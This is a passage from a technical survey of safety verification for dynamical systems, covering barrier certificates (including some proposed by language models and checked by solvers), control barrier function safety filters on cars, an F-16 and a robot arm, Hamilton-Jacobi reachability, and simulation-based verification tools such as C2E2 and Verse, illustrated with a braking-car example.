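The verifier is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that tries to determine whether a logical formula has a solution. The formula describes a violation of a barrier condition, such as "x is a starting state and B(x) > 0". If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the condition holds. The guarantee depends only on this proof, not on how the training went.

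The loop may never end, so Edwards and colleagues stopped each safety run after 25 rounds. On two benchmarks with two state variables, FOSSIL 2.0 succeeded in all ten runs, while the first version had succeeded in one of ten on one benchmark and five of ten on the other. On a benchmark with eight variables, FOSSIL 2.0 succeeded in seven of ten runs. The successful runs took 124 seconds on average, with about 32 seconds spent on training and most of the rest on verification.

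### Making the training loss itself the proof

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) removed the separate verifier. During training, their program passes whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples, and computes bounds on B over each set. We can compute such a bound by hand for the car. For speeds between 19 and 20 m/s and gaps between 28 and 30 m, v²/16 is at most 25, so B is at most 25 + 2 − 28 = −1 over the set.

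The loss has one part for each barrier condition:

- For the unsafe set, it penalises the lower bound on B unless this is positive.
- For the starting set, it penalises the upper bound on B if this is positive.
- For the boundary, it penalises the upper bound on dB/dt unless this is negative.

The third part takes more work because the boundary moves whenever training changes the network. At each training step, the program splits the state space into pieces and discards those where its bounds show that B can't be zero. For each remaining piece, it bounds the gradient of B and the values of f, then uses these to bound dB/dt. If the total loss is zero, all three conditions hold at every state, so the network is a valid certificate.

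The bounds can be loose, so the loss may stay above zero even when the network is a valid barrier. Splitting the space more finely tightens the bounds but takes longer.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, training from ten random initialisations on each. They compared it with FOSSIL, with SynNBC, which trains a network and checks it with sums of squares, and with PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial barriers directly. The table gives average times in seconds for six of the benchmarks. The success rate was 100% except where shown.

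| Equations | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
| Cubic | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| With an exponential and a sine | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | not supported | not supported |
| With sines | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | not supported | not supported |

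Only set-based training succeeded in every run on all 13 benchmarks. FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four of the 13, and almost 200 times faster on the one with an exponential, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. SynNBC and PRoTECT can't handle non-polynomial equations. They also failed on a polynomial benchmark with a parabola-shaped unsafe set, because they represent sets as boxes and no box fits that shape tightly.

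The number of variables makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. On every benchmark with more than three variables, the network was a single linear layer, so the boundary was flat. The two-variable benchmark with an exponential needed a much deeper network, and a single layer never solved it.

The perfect success rate also depended on settings chosen separately for each benchmark, including network size and how the program split the state space. In a separate experiment on the exponential benchmark, the deepest network succeeded in 90% of runs with one way of splitting, 40% with another and none with two others.

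### Certificates proposed by language models

If a checker can verify any candidate B, the candidates can come from a source with no guarantees of its own, such as a language model. A bad guess wastes time, but a sound checker won't accept it.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. In 68 of them, the language model also has to design the controller. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found valid certificates for 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o for 17. Taheri and colleagues then ran each model in a loop that retrieves a similar system it has already solved, asks the model for a B, tests this B at 5,000 sampled states, and passes it to an SMT solver if no sample violates a condition. The loop returns any failure to the model as feedback. With this loop, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46. Both models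 are now well behind the best available, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Ren and Zhao fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write down B from a description of the system. This avoids the difficulty with λB, because once B is known, λ and the other multipliers are the only unknowns and the check is an ordinary semidefinite programme. Their method succeeded on 61.0% of 1,000 test systems, compared with 58.7% for FOSSIL 2.0 and 36.4% for PENBMI, a solver that searches for B and the multipliers together. FOSSIL did better than their method on systems with two variables (95% against 82%) and worse on systems with five (24% against 50%).

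These test systems favour the language model. To get enough training data, Ren and Zhao worked backwards, choosing a random polynomial B and then constructing equations for which it is a certificate:

f = −∇B + S∇B

Here S is a skew-symmetric matrix, so the second term moves the state without changing B, while the first moves it down the gradient of B. Therefore dB/dt = −|∇B|², which is never positive. The test systems were generated in the same way, and equations from engineering rarely have this form. However, the model also found a valid certificate for a three-variable system from the literature. The check relies on a numerical solver, so the earlier caution about rounding also applies.

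*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter checker. A language model proposes a certificate, and LLM2Cert sends each condition to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every proof step. A second model writes the Lean proofs and uses the error messages to repair them. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that their conditions imply safety, which guards against mistakes like the one in the 2004 theorem.

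They tested it on 105 systems, some of which required proofs of stability instead of safety. The program verified certificates for 81 systems, 63 of them on the first proposal. With SMT solvers alone it verified 57, and with Lean alone 60. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 81 certificates, the SMT solvers verified all 41 for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems. Lean verified 34 of those 40, but took about ten minutes each.

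Cao and colleagues also found that older tools often prove slightly weaker conditions than the stated ones. Some leave out a small region around an equilibrium, and others accept a numerical tolerance. Of the 49 systems that FOSSIL 2.0 supports, it verified eight under its own conditions within the time limit, and five of these results also held under the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 38 of the same 49. Another tool, which trains polynomial networks and checks them with sums of squares, verified seven of eight systems, but only three of its certificates passed the strict recheck.

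### What each search needs from the equations

All these methods require a known f, but in different forms. Sum-of-squares programming needs f to be polynomial, or to become polynomial after a change of variables. The train-and-check loop needs a formula that its solver can handle. One of Cao and colleagues' examples has a cosine in its equations and an unbounded state space. Of their four SMT solvers, Z3 and Yices don't support cosines, dReal does but requires bounded variables, and cvc5 accepted the problem but ran out of time. Lean accepted a proof on the third attempt, and that proof used only one fact about the cosine, that it is never less than −1.

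A language model doesn't change these requirements, because they come from the checker. Set-based training has the weakest requirement, needing only a way to compute bounds on f over any small region. Interval arithmetic provides this for most explicit formulas. A table of measured brake forces with straight lines between the entries would meet this requirement, even though it isn't a polynomial.

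## Control barrier functions: correcting a controller's commands

A barrier certificate proves that a system is safe under one particular controller. If engineers change the controller, they need a new proof, and if a human driver chooses the commands, there is no formula u = k(x) to analyse. A control barrier function avoids this problem by restricting the commands while the system runs. Any controller can propose a command, and a program called a safety filter changes the command only if it would violate the barrier condition.

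Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) set out the standard form of the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. A function h describes the safe set, which consists of all states where h(x) ≥ 0. It is a control barrier function if, at every state, at least one available command u gives

h' ≥ −αh,

where h' is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. With B = −h and λ = −α, this is the condition dB/dt ≤ λB that we met for certificates, so h never drops below zero if the filter always picks such a command. For a certificate, the motion under the fixed controller has to satisfy the condition. Here it is enough that some command does.

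Earlier definitions required h' ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which would stop a car from using any of its safety margin. A theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s requires h' ≥ 0 only on the boundary, but a controller that reacts only there has to change its command abruptly and may switch rapidly back and forth. The condition with α avoids both problems.

The general form of the condition replaces αh with α(h), where α is any increasing function that is zero at zero. The earlier x³ counterexample works again under this form, because h = −x³ satisfies the condition with α(h) = 3h^(2/3). In the overview *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) therefore require the gradient of h to be non-zero on the boundary, and note that the 2016 proof relied on this requirement without stating it.

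### Finding the nearest allowed command

The method assumes that the equations of motion are control-affine, meaning that they have the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f gives the motion when the input is zero, and g describes how the input changes it. Many vehicles and robots fit this form when u is a force, a torque or an acceleration. By the chain rule,

h' = ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u.

Once the filter knows the current state, everything in this expression except u is a known number. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, even if f, g and h are highly nonlinear functions of the state. The filter solves the following problem at each time step:

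minimise |u − u_desired|² subject to ∇h · f + ∇h · g u ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and solvers can handle small ones in about a millisecond. With a single constraint and no input limits, there is a formula for the answer. Further safety requirements add more inequalities. Ames and colleagues also add a performance goal, such as reaching a set speed, as a soft constraint, which the solution may violate with a penalty, but it must still satisfy the safety constraint.

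### The car's filter

Let u be the car's acceleration, so that d' = −v and v' = u, and suppose it can range from −8 to 6 m/s². In control-affine form, f is (−v, 0) and g is (0, 1). We can reuse the braking barrier with its sign reversed:

h = d − 2 − v²/16.

This is how many metres the car would have to spare if it braked fully from now on. Its rate of change is −v − vu/8. With α = 1 per second, the condition h' ≥ −h becomes

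u ≤ 8h/v − 8.

At 20 m/s, the filter's limit depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | −8 |
| 42 | 15 | −2 |
| 47 | 20 | 0 |
| 62 | 35 | 6 |

If the driver asks to accelerate at 3 m/s² at a gap of 42 m, the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead. If the driver is braking at 4 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. At every safe state, 8h/v is nonnegative, so full braking satisfies the condition and the filter has at least one command to choose from.

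The constant α determines how early the filter starts to limit the controller's commands. With α = 5, the limit at 20 m/s becomes 2h − 8, and the filter starts forcing the car to slow down at a gap of 31 m instead of 47 m. Both versions keep the car safe in the model, but the one with α = 5 requires harder braking and leaves less room for error.

### When the command doesn't affect h directly

Although the safety requirement is only about the gap, h = d − 2 doesn't work as the barrier function because its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u. The condition −v ≥ −(d − 2) therefore holds or fails regardless of what the filter commands. At 20 m/s and a gap of 25 m it holds, so the filter would allow full acceleration, although the car needs 27 m to stop in time. At the same speed and a gap of 21 m, the condition fails for every command.

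Xiao and Belta (2019) show the same failure for a car following another car, in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*. The relative degree of h is the number of times we must differentiate h along the motion before u appears. It is two for h = d − 2, since h'' = −u, and one for the stopping-distance barrier. Limits on position usually have relative degree two when the command is a force or an acceleration.

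The remedy is to build a second barrier from the first. Define

ψ = h' + α₁h

and require ψ' ≥ −α₂ψ. If ψ starts at or above zero, it stays there, so h' ≥ −α₁h and h stays at or above zero too. For the car, ψ = α₁(d − 2) − v, and the condition becomes

u ≤ α₂ψ − α₁v.

A constraint with a higher relative degree needs a longer chain of functions. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers only states where every function in the chain is non-negative.

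This can exclude many states that are safe. With α₁ = 1, a gap of 22 m is allowed at 20 m/s, but the filter would then have to brake at 20 m/s², far more than the car can manage. Reducing α₁ to 0.4 lowers the braking required at 20 m/s to 8 m/s², but raises the minimum gap to 52 m, almost twice what the car needs to stop safely. Xiao and Belta allow nonlinear functions in place of α₁h and α₂ψ, and found in cruise-control simulations that the results depended heavily on which functions they chose.

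### What the filter needs while running

The filter calculates h' from f and g at every step, so its guarantee depends on both being right. (A later section covers what happens when they are not.)

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the current state. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 42 m, but its speed sensor reads 19 m/s. The filter calculates an acceleration limit of about −0.7 m/s² instead of −2 m/s². Errors are harder to bound when the estimate comes from a camera, a case discussed later.

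The guarantee assumes that the filter updates its command continuously. In practice, as Xiao and Belta describe, a computer solves the quadratic programme at intervals and holds each command constant until the next update. At 20 m/s and a gap of 62 m, our filter allows an acceleration of 6 m/s². If it held that command for a full second, the car would reach 26 m/s with a gap of 39 m. Its stopping distance would then be 42.25 m, so it would hit the obstacle. Holding the command for only a tenth of a second leaves h at about 31 m. To preserve the guarantee, an engineer has to bound how much h can change between updates and add a margin for that change.

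### Input limits

If commands could be arbitrarily large, the filter could satisfy the barrier condition wherever ∇h · g is non-zero. Real brakes and motors have limits, and *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) points out that there may be no command that satisfies both the limits and the barrier condition. The quadratic programme then has no solution.

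Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², but the filter still uses v²/16 as the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, the car now needs a gap of 42 m, but the filter doesn't run out of allowed commands until the gap falls below 34.5 m. At 36 m, for example, the filter finds an allowed command even though the car can no longer avoid entering the unsafe set. A feasible programme at one moment therefore doesn't prove that the next one will be feasible. To guarantee feasibility throughout the safe set, h must satisfy the control barrier condition everywhere in that set with the real input limits.

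Tighter input limits also mean a smaller safe set. In an example from *An Iterative Method to Learn a Linear Control Barrier Function* (2022), the computed safe set was significantly smaller with the input limited to ±9 than with no limit.

One way to build the limits into h is to choose a manoeuvre that the system can always carry out, such as full braking, and simulate it from the current state. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues defines h as the smallest safety margin along that simulated trajectory. With full braking as the manoeuvre and d − 2 as the margin, this definition gives exactly the car's h. In the version called the backup set method, the simulation is finite and must end in a small set where the manoeuvre is known to keep the system safe indefinitely.

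Finding such a manoeuvre and set can be difficult. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) consider a car braking with its left and right wheels on surfaces with different friction. Braking as hard as possible on both sides could spin the car, while braking equally on both sides would lengthen the stop. Earlier work often relied on physical intuition to choose the backup set and did not always check that the system would stay in it. Gacsi and colleagues instead construct the set as an ellipsoid around a steady operating point, small enough that the backup controller never reaches its limits inside it. Their construction requires the driver's steering angle to change slowly. They tested the resulting filter on a simulated four-wheel car.

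### The largest possible safe set

The backup set method finds only the states from which one chosen manoeuvre works. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability considers all possible commands and works backwards from the unsafe set to find every state from which the system can be forced into that set within a given time. The remaining states form the largest set that any controller can keep safe for that long.

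*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as a game between the control input, chosen to avoid the unsafe set, and the disturbance, chosen to push the system into it. The disturbance may respond instantly to the control. Wind doesn't really do this, but whatever the controller does, some possible gust would be the worst one for it.

A program can solve the game approximately on a grid:

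1. Give each grid point a value V, equal to its signed distance from the unsafe set. For the car, V starts as d − 2.
2. At each point, find the command that gives the highest V after a short time step, assuming the worst disturbance.
3. If the result is below the point's current value, replace the current value with it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time steps add up to the chosen time limit.

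As the time step shrinks, this procedure approaches the solution of a partial differential equation,

∂V/∂s = min(0, max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w)),

where s is the length of time covered so far and f now includes the control and the disturbance. States with positive V are safe, and the maximising u is a command that keeps them safe. For the car, the best command is always full braking, so V becomes d − 2 − v²/16 once s is long enough for the car to stop. The filter's safe set was therefore already the largest possible.

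The method handles nonlinear equations and sets of any shape, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, the braking car needs 10,000 cells, while a system with six state variables needs 10¹², which would take four terabytes to store at four bytes per cell. Engineers have therefore usually computed V in advance, which typically takes minutes to hours, and looked it up while the system was running.

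Weekly and Bayen (2026) made the computation fast enough to repeat while a robot is moving, so the robot could update its safe set as the wind or the obstacles change. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, they report that their solver took 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card for a pursuit problem with three state variables and 51 points per axis. A problem with four variables took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51. They say that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they recommend other methods for problems with more than four.

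Grid solutions are also approximations, which become exact only as the cells shrink. On the four-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen's program, at its default settings, computed a set of unavoidably unsafe states about 7% smaller than a standard program's, mostly because the two programs treated the edges of the grid differently. If the smaller set is wrong, some of the states it leaves out are unsafe. A filter based on such a grid needs a margin for numerical error for its guarantee to be sound.

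The equations for some larger systems split into parts that a program can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues describe one such system, a quadrotor near hover with ten state variables. Neural networks can approximate V for still larger systems, but then the network's errors need a bound too. *CrossSafe* (2026) cites work that bounds these errors statistically, so the safety guarantee holds only with some probability.

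### Tests on aircraft and robots

Early hardware tests were small. The 2019 overview describes wheeled robots that used a filter to stay in a lane and keep a minimum following time behind another robot. In a larger test in September 2024, a filter supervised human pilots in a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*.

Their model of the aircraft had eight state variables and two inputs, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the acceleration in g that the pilot feels. It treated the aircraft as a point mass and ignored wind. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. A quadratic programme would have needed the gradient of h along this simulated turn, which is expensive to compute for so many variables. The filter instead blended the pilot's command with the backup command:

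u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β is positive, and λ is 1 whenever h is zero or below. The pilot has almost full control far from the boundary, but the backup controller has full control at the boundary, so the state can't cross it.

The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights, with pilots trying to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between those altitudes. The filter also kept the aircraft out of restricted airspace in all the tests. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 scenarios, but the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter had capped the commanded load factor, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple lag in the model. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept trying to descend below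 the altitude floor. In earlier tests, the same kind of filter brought a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h to a stop before it crossed a virtual wall.

A filter can also correct the commands of a neural network that has no safety proof. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, placed one after π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm based on camera images and written instructions. The filter doesn't depend on how the model computes its commands. It treats the joint velocities as the control input, so its equations of motion simply have each joint move at the commanded velocity. The guarantee carries over to the real arm only if a separate low-level controller follows those velocities closely.

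A program computes the barrier function h from a three-dimensional map of the robot's surroundings. It solves Poisson's equation in the free space, with h set to zero on the surfaces of obstacles, and the solution is positive everywhere in the free space. The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and any object it is holding, with a margin that covers the surface between those points.

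Wilkinson and colleagues compared π0.5 alone, their filter, and VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the end of the arm. Each was tested in 1,600 simulated episodes:

| Outcome (% of episodes) | π0.5 alone | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 23.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 |
| Task completed | 49.1 | 68.1 | 55.5 |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3 | 54.4 | 52.1 |

In principle, a filter that covers the whole arm should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and simulated contacts that stopped the arm from following its commanded velocities. In each case the filter's assumptions failed, and the 91.2% measures how often they held in the simulation.

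They also ran the system on a real arm. π0.5 produced commands 10 times a second, the map and barrier updated 40 times a second, and the filter ran 150 times a second. The arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. There were too few trials to estimate a failure rate. The filter also can't protect against an obstacle that moves too fast for the map to track or the arm to avoid.

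Avoiding collisions can prevent a robot from finishing its task. In one group of simulated tasks, VLPSA reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because π0.5 kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching. The filter looks for the smallest change to the current command, without planning ahead. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how a filter can make a well-behaved controller circle forever, drift away without limit or come to rest in the wrong place. For example, a robot heading straight for a goal behind a round obstacle may stop in front of the obstacle. Chen, Mestres and colleagues reduce such problems by optimising the controller and the filter together, so far for linear systems.

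*Winning a Won Game* (2026) builds the goal into the filter. In its test, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables had to cross a 25 cm gap, using a controller that could only make it walk towards the far side. In 1,000 simulated episodes per filter, a filter that only avoided failure rarely got the robot across. One designed to reach the far side as well often did, but the robot could still fall on landing. The new filter also required the robot to remain safe after landing, and it succeeded significantly more often than either. It worked on the real robot too. A grid with only ten points per axis would need 10³⁶ points for this robot, so the filter was trained in simulation and lacks the guarantee that a known f and g would give.

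## Discrepancy functions: from a few simulations to all starting states

Barrier certificates avoid computing trajectories. The second family of proofs uses simulations to draw conclusions about starting states that nobody has simulated. A discrepancy function makes this possible by bounding how far apart two trajectories can get.

Write ξ(x, t) for the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x. A function β is a discrepancy function if it meets two conditions:

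1. For any starting states x and x′ and any time t, the distance between ξ(x, t) and ξ(x′, t) is at most β(x, x′, t).
2. At any fixed time t, β(x, x′, t) goes to zero as x′ approaches x.

Fan and Mitra (2015) use this form in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*. Duggirala and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2013, also allowed distance measures other than straight-line distance.

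The first condition makes the method sound. If we simulate from x and widen the result by β, the tube contains every trajectory that starts near x. But a constant bound of 1,000 km would also meet this condition for the braking car, and a tube that wide would always overlap the unsafe set. The second condition rules out such bounds by ensuring that we can make the tubes as thin as we like by using smaller neighbourhoods, which gives relative completeness. Trajectories may still drift apart over time, as long as the bound shrinks as their starting states get closer.

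If two cars brake from 20 m/s with different gaps d and d′, the difference between their gaps stays constant, so for these starts we can take β = |d − d′|. For any system whose equations have a Lipschitz constant L, we can use a cruder bound, the starting distance multiplied by e^(Lt). For the car L is 1, so this bound grows by a factor of 12.2 over the 2.5 seconds of braking, although the true distance doesn't grow.

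### Simulate, widen, split

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Cover the starting set with finitely many balls, each centred on an allowed starting state.
2. Simulate from each centre with a validated solver, which returns a small region for each time step.
3. Widen these regions by the largest value β takes over the ball. The result is a tube containing every trajectory that starts in the ball.
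4. If the tube misses the unsafe set, discard the ball. If one of the simulated regions lies entirely inside the unsafe set, stop and return "unsafe", with the simulation as a counterexample.
5. If neither is true, replace the ball with balls of half the radius, make the simulation more precise, and repeat.

When no balls are left, the algorithm returns "safe".

Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s with a gap between 28 and 30 m. One ball, with its centre at 29 m and a radius of 1 m, covers all these gaps. The simulation ends with a gap of 4 m. With β = |d − d′|, the tube reaches down to 3 m, so a single simulation proves that every start is safe. With the Lipschitz bound, the tube extends 12.2 m either side of the simulation, and the algorithm has to split the ball several times:

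| Radius (m) | Balls simulated | Balls proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.0625 | 4 | 4 |

It takes 19 simulations instead of one. The smallest balls are needed only for gaps below 28.5 m, where the safety margin is narrowest.

Duggirala and colleagues proved that both answers their version of this algorithm can give, safe and unsafe, are correct, and that the algorithm is relatively complete. In the robustly safe case, once the balls are small enough and the simulations precise enough, each tube uses up at most three-quarters of the safety margin, so it misses the unsafe set. In the unsafe case, the proof assumes that the unsafe set is open, meaning it doesn't include its boundary. Trajectories that start close enough to an unsafe one are then unsafe too, and the algorithm eventually simulates one of them.

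Neither argument works for a system that is safe with no margin, such as the car with gaps from 27 m. For any radius r, the lowest ball is centred at 27 + r, and the simulation from there ends at 2 + r, which is safe. But with the Lipschitz bound, the tube reaches down to 2 − 11.2r, which is below 2 m for every positive r, so the algorithm never stops splitting. The exact β doesn't help, because the numerical error in the simulation is enough to push the tube below 2 m.

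Mitra (2014), in *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations*, used the same tools to check whether one system (such as a car under cyberattack) always stays within a distance c of another (the same car working normally). The procedure is guaranteed to stop if the systems stay within c/2 of each other, or if some behaviour of the first is more than 2c from every behaviour of the second. With c = 1 m, it might therefore run forever if the largest deviation is between 0.5 and 2 m.

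A margin doesn't make the problem easy either. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proved that for certain robust systems, deciding whether one state can reach another is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Problems this hard are widely believed to need more than polynomial time in the worst case.

### Switching between modes

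The 2013 algorithm also handles systems that change modes at roughly known times. It computes the tube for the first mode and uses the part that falls within the switching period as the starting set for the next mode. Any excess width in the first tube carries over into this starting set, and the second mode's β enlarges it further. With Lipschitz bounds, the radius of a ball grows by a factor of 1.65 during half a second of cruising and then by 12.2 during 2.5 seconds of braking, or about 20 in total.

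This excess can produce false alarms. Suppose the car cruises at 20 m/s from a gap of 37.2 to 38.2 m and brakes after 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The gap is then between 27.2 and 30.2 m, which is enough to brake safely. But the tube computed from a single ball with the Lipschitz bound extends down to 26.9 m, a gap that would be unsafe to brake from but that the car never reaches.

The algorithm can therefore return a third result for each mode, that the starting set was too coarse to decide. When this happens, it halves the radius of the original balls and starts again from the first mode. Duggirala and colleagues proved that the procedure remains sound and relatively complete.

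In many systems, a switch depends on the state rather than the clock. *C2E2* (Duggirala, Mitra and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to these systems by labelling each region of a tube "must" if the system definitely reaches it, or "may" if it could be a product of over-approximation. If a "must" region lies entirely inside a guard, the region after the switch is also "must". If it only partly overlaps the guard, the next region is "may", and so is everything that follows from it. The program returns "safe" only if all regions of both kinds miss the unsafe set, and "unsafe" only if a "must" region lies entirely inside that set.

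This version is guaranteed to finish only if the answer stays the same when the starting set, unsafe set, guards and invariants grow or shrink slightly. Guards that are thin surfaces are a problem because a region with any width across the surface can't lie entirely inside them. For example, the car switches from braking to stopped at the guard v = 0, which can't contain a region that covers a range of speeds. For such models, the C2E2 program verifies a slightly perturbed model instead.

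### The early experiments

Researchers had been trying to get proofs from simulations since at least 2000, according to the slides *Datadriven verification*. Earlier methods mostly gave firm guarantees only for linear systems. The program Breach, for example, estimated how far trajectories spread apart, but its estimate could be too small for nonlinear systems.

Duggirala and colleagues first compared three discrepancy functions on the damped electrical circuit mentioned earlier. Its state is (u, v), with u' = v and v' = −2u − 2v. The starting set had u between 3 and 5 and v = 0, and the aim was to prove that u stays at or below 3 between times 1 and 1.2. The algorithm needed 70 simulations with the Lipschitz bound, and 10 with either a contraction metric or an incremental Lyapunov function. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance in which neighbouring trajectories always get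 closer. An incremental Lyapunov function is a function of two states that decreases as both move along their trajectories.

The circuit settles to zero, but the Lipschitz bound grows by a factor of 33 by time 1.2. Ten balls with the initial radius of 0.1 cover the starting set, so the two better bounds required no splitting.

They then compared C2E2 with Flow* and Ariadne, which compute reachable sets from the equations without covering the starting set with simulations. Each run covered 10 units of time:

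| System | Variables | Simulations | C2E2 (s) | Flow* (s) | Ariadne (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 36 | 1.56 | 10.54 | 56.57 |
| Brusselator (a chemical reaction) | 2 | 115 | 5.26 | 16.77 | 72.75 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 17 | 0.75 | 8.93 | 98.36 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 62 | 1.43 | 90.96 | 270.61 |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 84 | 3.68 | 48.63 | 763.32 |

C2E2 was the fastest on every system, but its users had to supply a discrepancy function. For these five systems, Duggirala and colleagues took one from earlier papers, and the times don't include the work of finding it.

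C2E2's speed also depended on the initial radius of the balls. For the Van der Pol oscillator, it ran 17 simulations with an initial radius of 0.2. It ran 96 with a radius of 0.5, because it had to split balls repeatedly, and 120 with a radius of 0.01, because it started with so many balls.

The 2015 tests included safe and unsafe versions of four systems. C2E2 took 17.7 seconds to prove that a model of a heart cell with a pacemaker was safe, but only 1.9 seconds to find a violation in the unsafe version. For a nonlinear navigation problem, the times were 124 and 4.9 seconds. Proving safety can take longer because the proof has to cover every ball, while a single bad simulation is enough to show that a system is unsafe. For an inverted pendulum, though, the two times were almost the same.

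The method also works despite some gaps in the model. In one of the 2013 examples, a controller keeps an estimate θ̂ of an unknown constant θ, and the equation for y is y' = −σy + θ − θ̂. Subtracting one trajectory's equation from another's cancels θ, so the bound on the distance between them doesn't depend on its value. The simulations do depend on θ, so they have to come from running a system that has the true value built in.

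### The cost of more dimensions

Halving the radius of the balls doubles the number needed to cover a line segment and roughly quadruples the number needed to cover a square. In n dimensions, it multiplies the number by up to about 2ⁿ, which is 64 for six dimensions and nearly 17 million for 24. The algorithm splits only the balls whose safety it can't decide, so the actual increase is often smaller.

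For the same reason, a loose discrepancy function requires more computation. If β is ten times larger than necessary, the balls may have to be ten times smaller, which in six dimensions means up to a million times as many balls.

The number of balls needed to cover the starting set depends on how many directions the set has width in, which can be lower than the number of state variables. The circuit has two variables, but its starting set is a line segment, so halving the radius only doubles the number of balls. Duggirala and colleagues also tested groups of three to six vehicles with four variables each. The number of simulations doubled with each added vehicle, from 32 to 256, and the time rose from 5.5 to 54 seconds. Halving the ranges of all four variables for each added vehicle would have multiplied the number of simulations by 16 each time.

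Extending the time limit adds relatively little computing time, at least for stable systems. Verifying the Van der Pol oscillator for 10, 20 and 40 units of time took 0.74, 1.66 and 4.37 seconds.

### From C2E2 to Verse

According to the University of Illinois' *c2e2 tool* page, versions of C2E2 since 2016 compute the discrepancy function automatically from the equations, and the latest release listed is from summer 2020. C2E2 is no longer the main program of the group that built it. The group's current software list, the University of Illinois' *code and data from our lab*, begins with a newer program called Verse and doesn't include C2E2.

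Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Verse* that few people outside the formal verification community had adopted such programs because they were hard to use. Most required the user to write a model in a special language, spelling out every mode and switch. In Verse, the user writes each vehicle's decision rules in Python and supplies a simulator for its motion. Verse then works out the modes and switches and calls another program to compute the tubes.

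This convenience can weaken the guarantee. Verse most often uses DryVR, which estimates the discrepancy function from sampled simulations, so a "safe" result is only as reliable as that estimate. C2E2 instead derives its bound from the model's equations.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Verse program verified a scenario with seven cars and 37 combinations of modes in 90 seconds on a laptop. The paper also compares Verse with CORA and JuliaReach, which compute how whole sets of states evolve under the equations. On a nonlinear system with seven variables, Verse took 0.9 seconds, against 154 for CORA and 13 for JuliaReach, and computed the tightest final set.

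Verse does much worse on systems that switch often. For a gearbox with frequent impacts, Verse's final set was 1,915 times as wide as the starting set, compared with 17.6 times for CORA and 2.2 for JuliaReach. Verse stores sets as boxes, which record a range for each variable but not how the variables are related. For example, a box of gaps and speeds can't record that faster cars have smaller gaps. At each switch, Verse has to fit a new box around the states that switch, which adds more unreachable states.

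They found the same effect with a controller that reads its sensors 100 times a second. When they modelled each reading as a switch, the final set was 105 times as wide as the starting set after one second. When they put the readings inside the simulator, it was only 1.2 times as wide.

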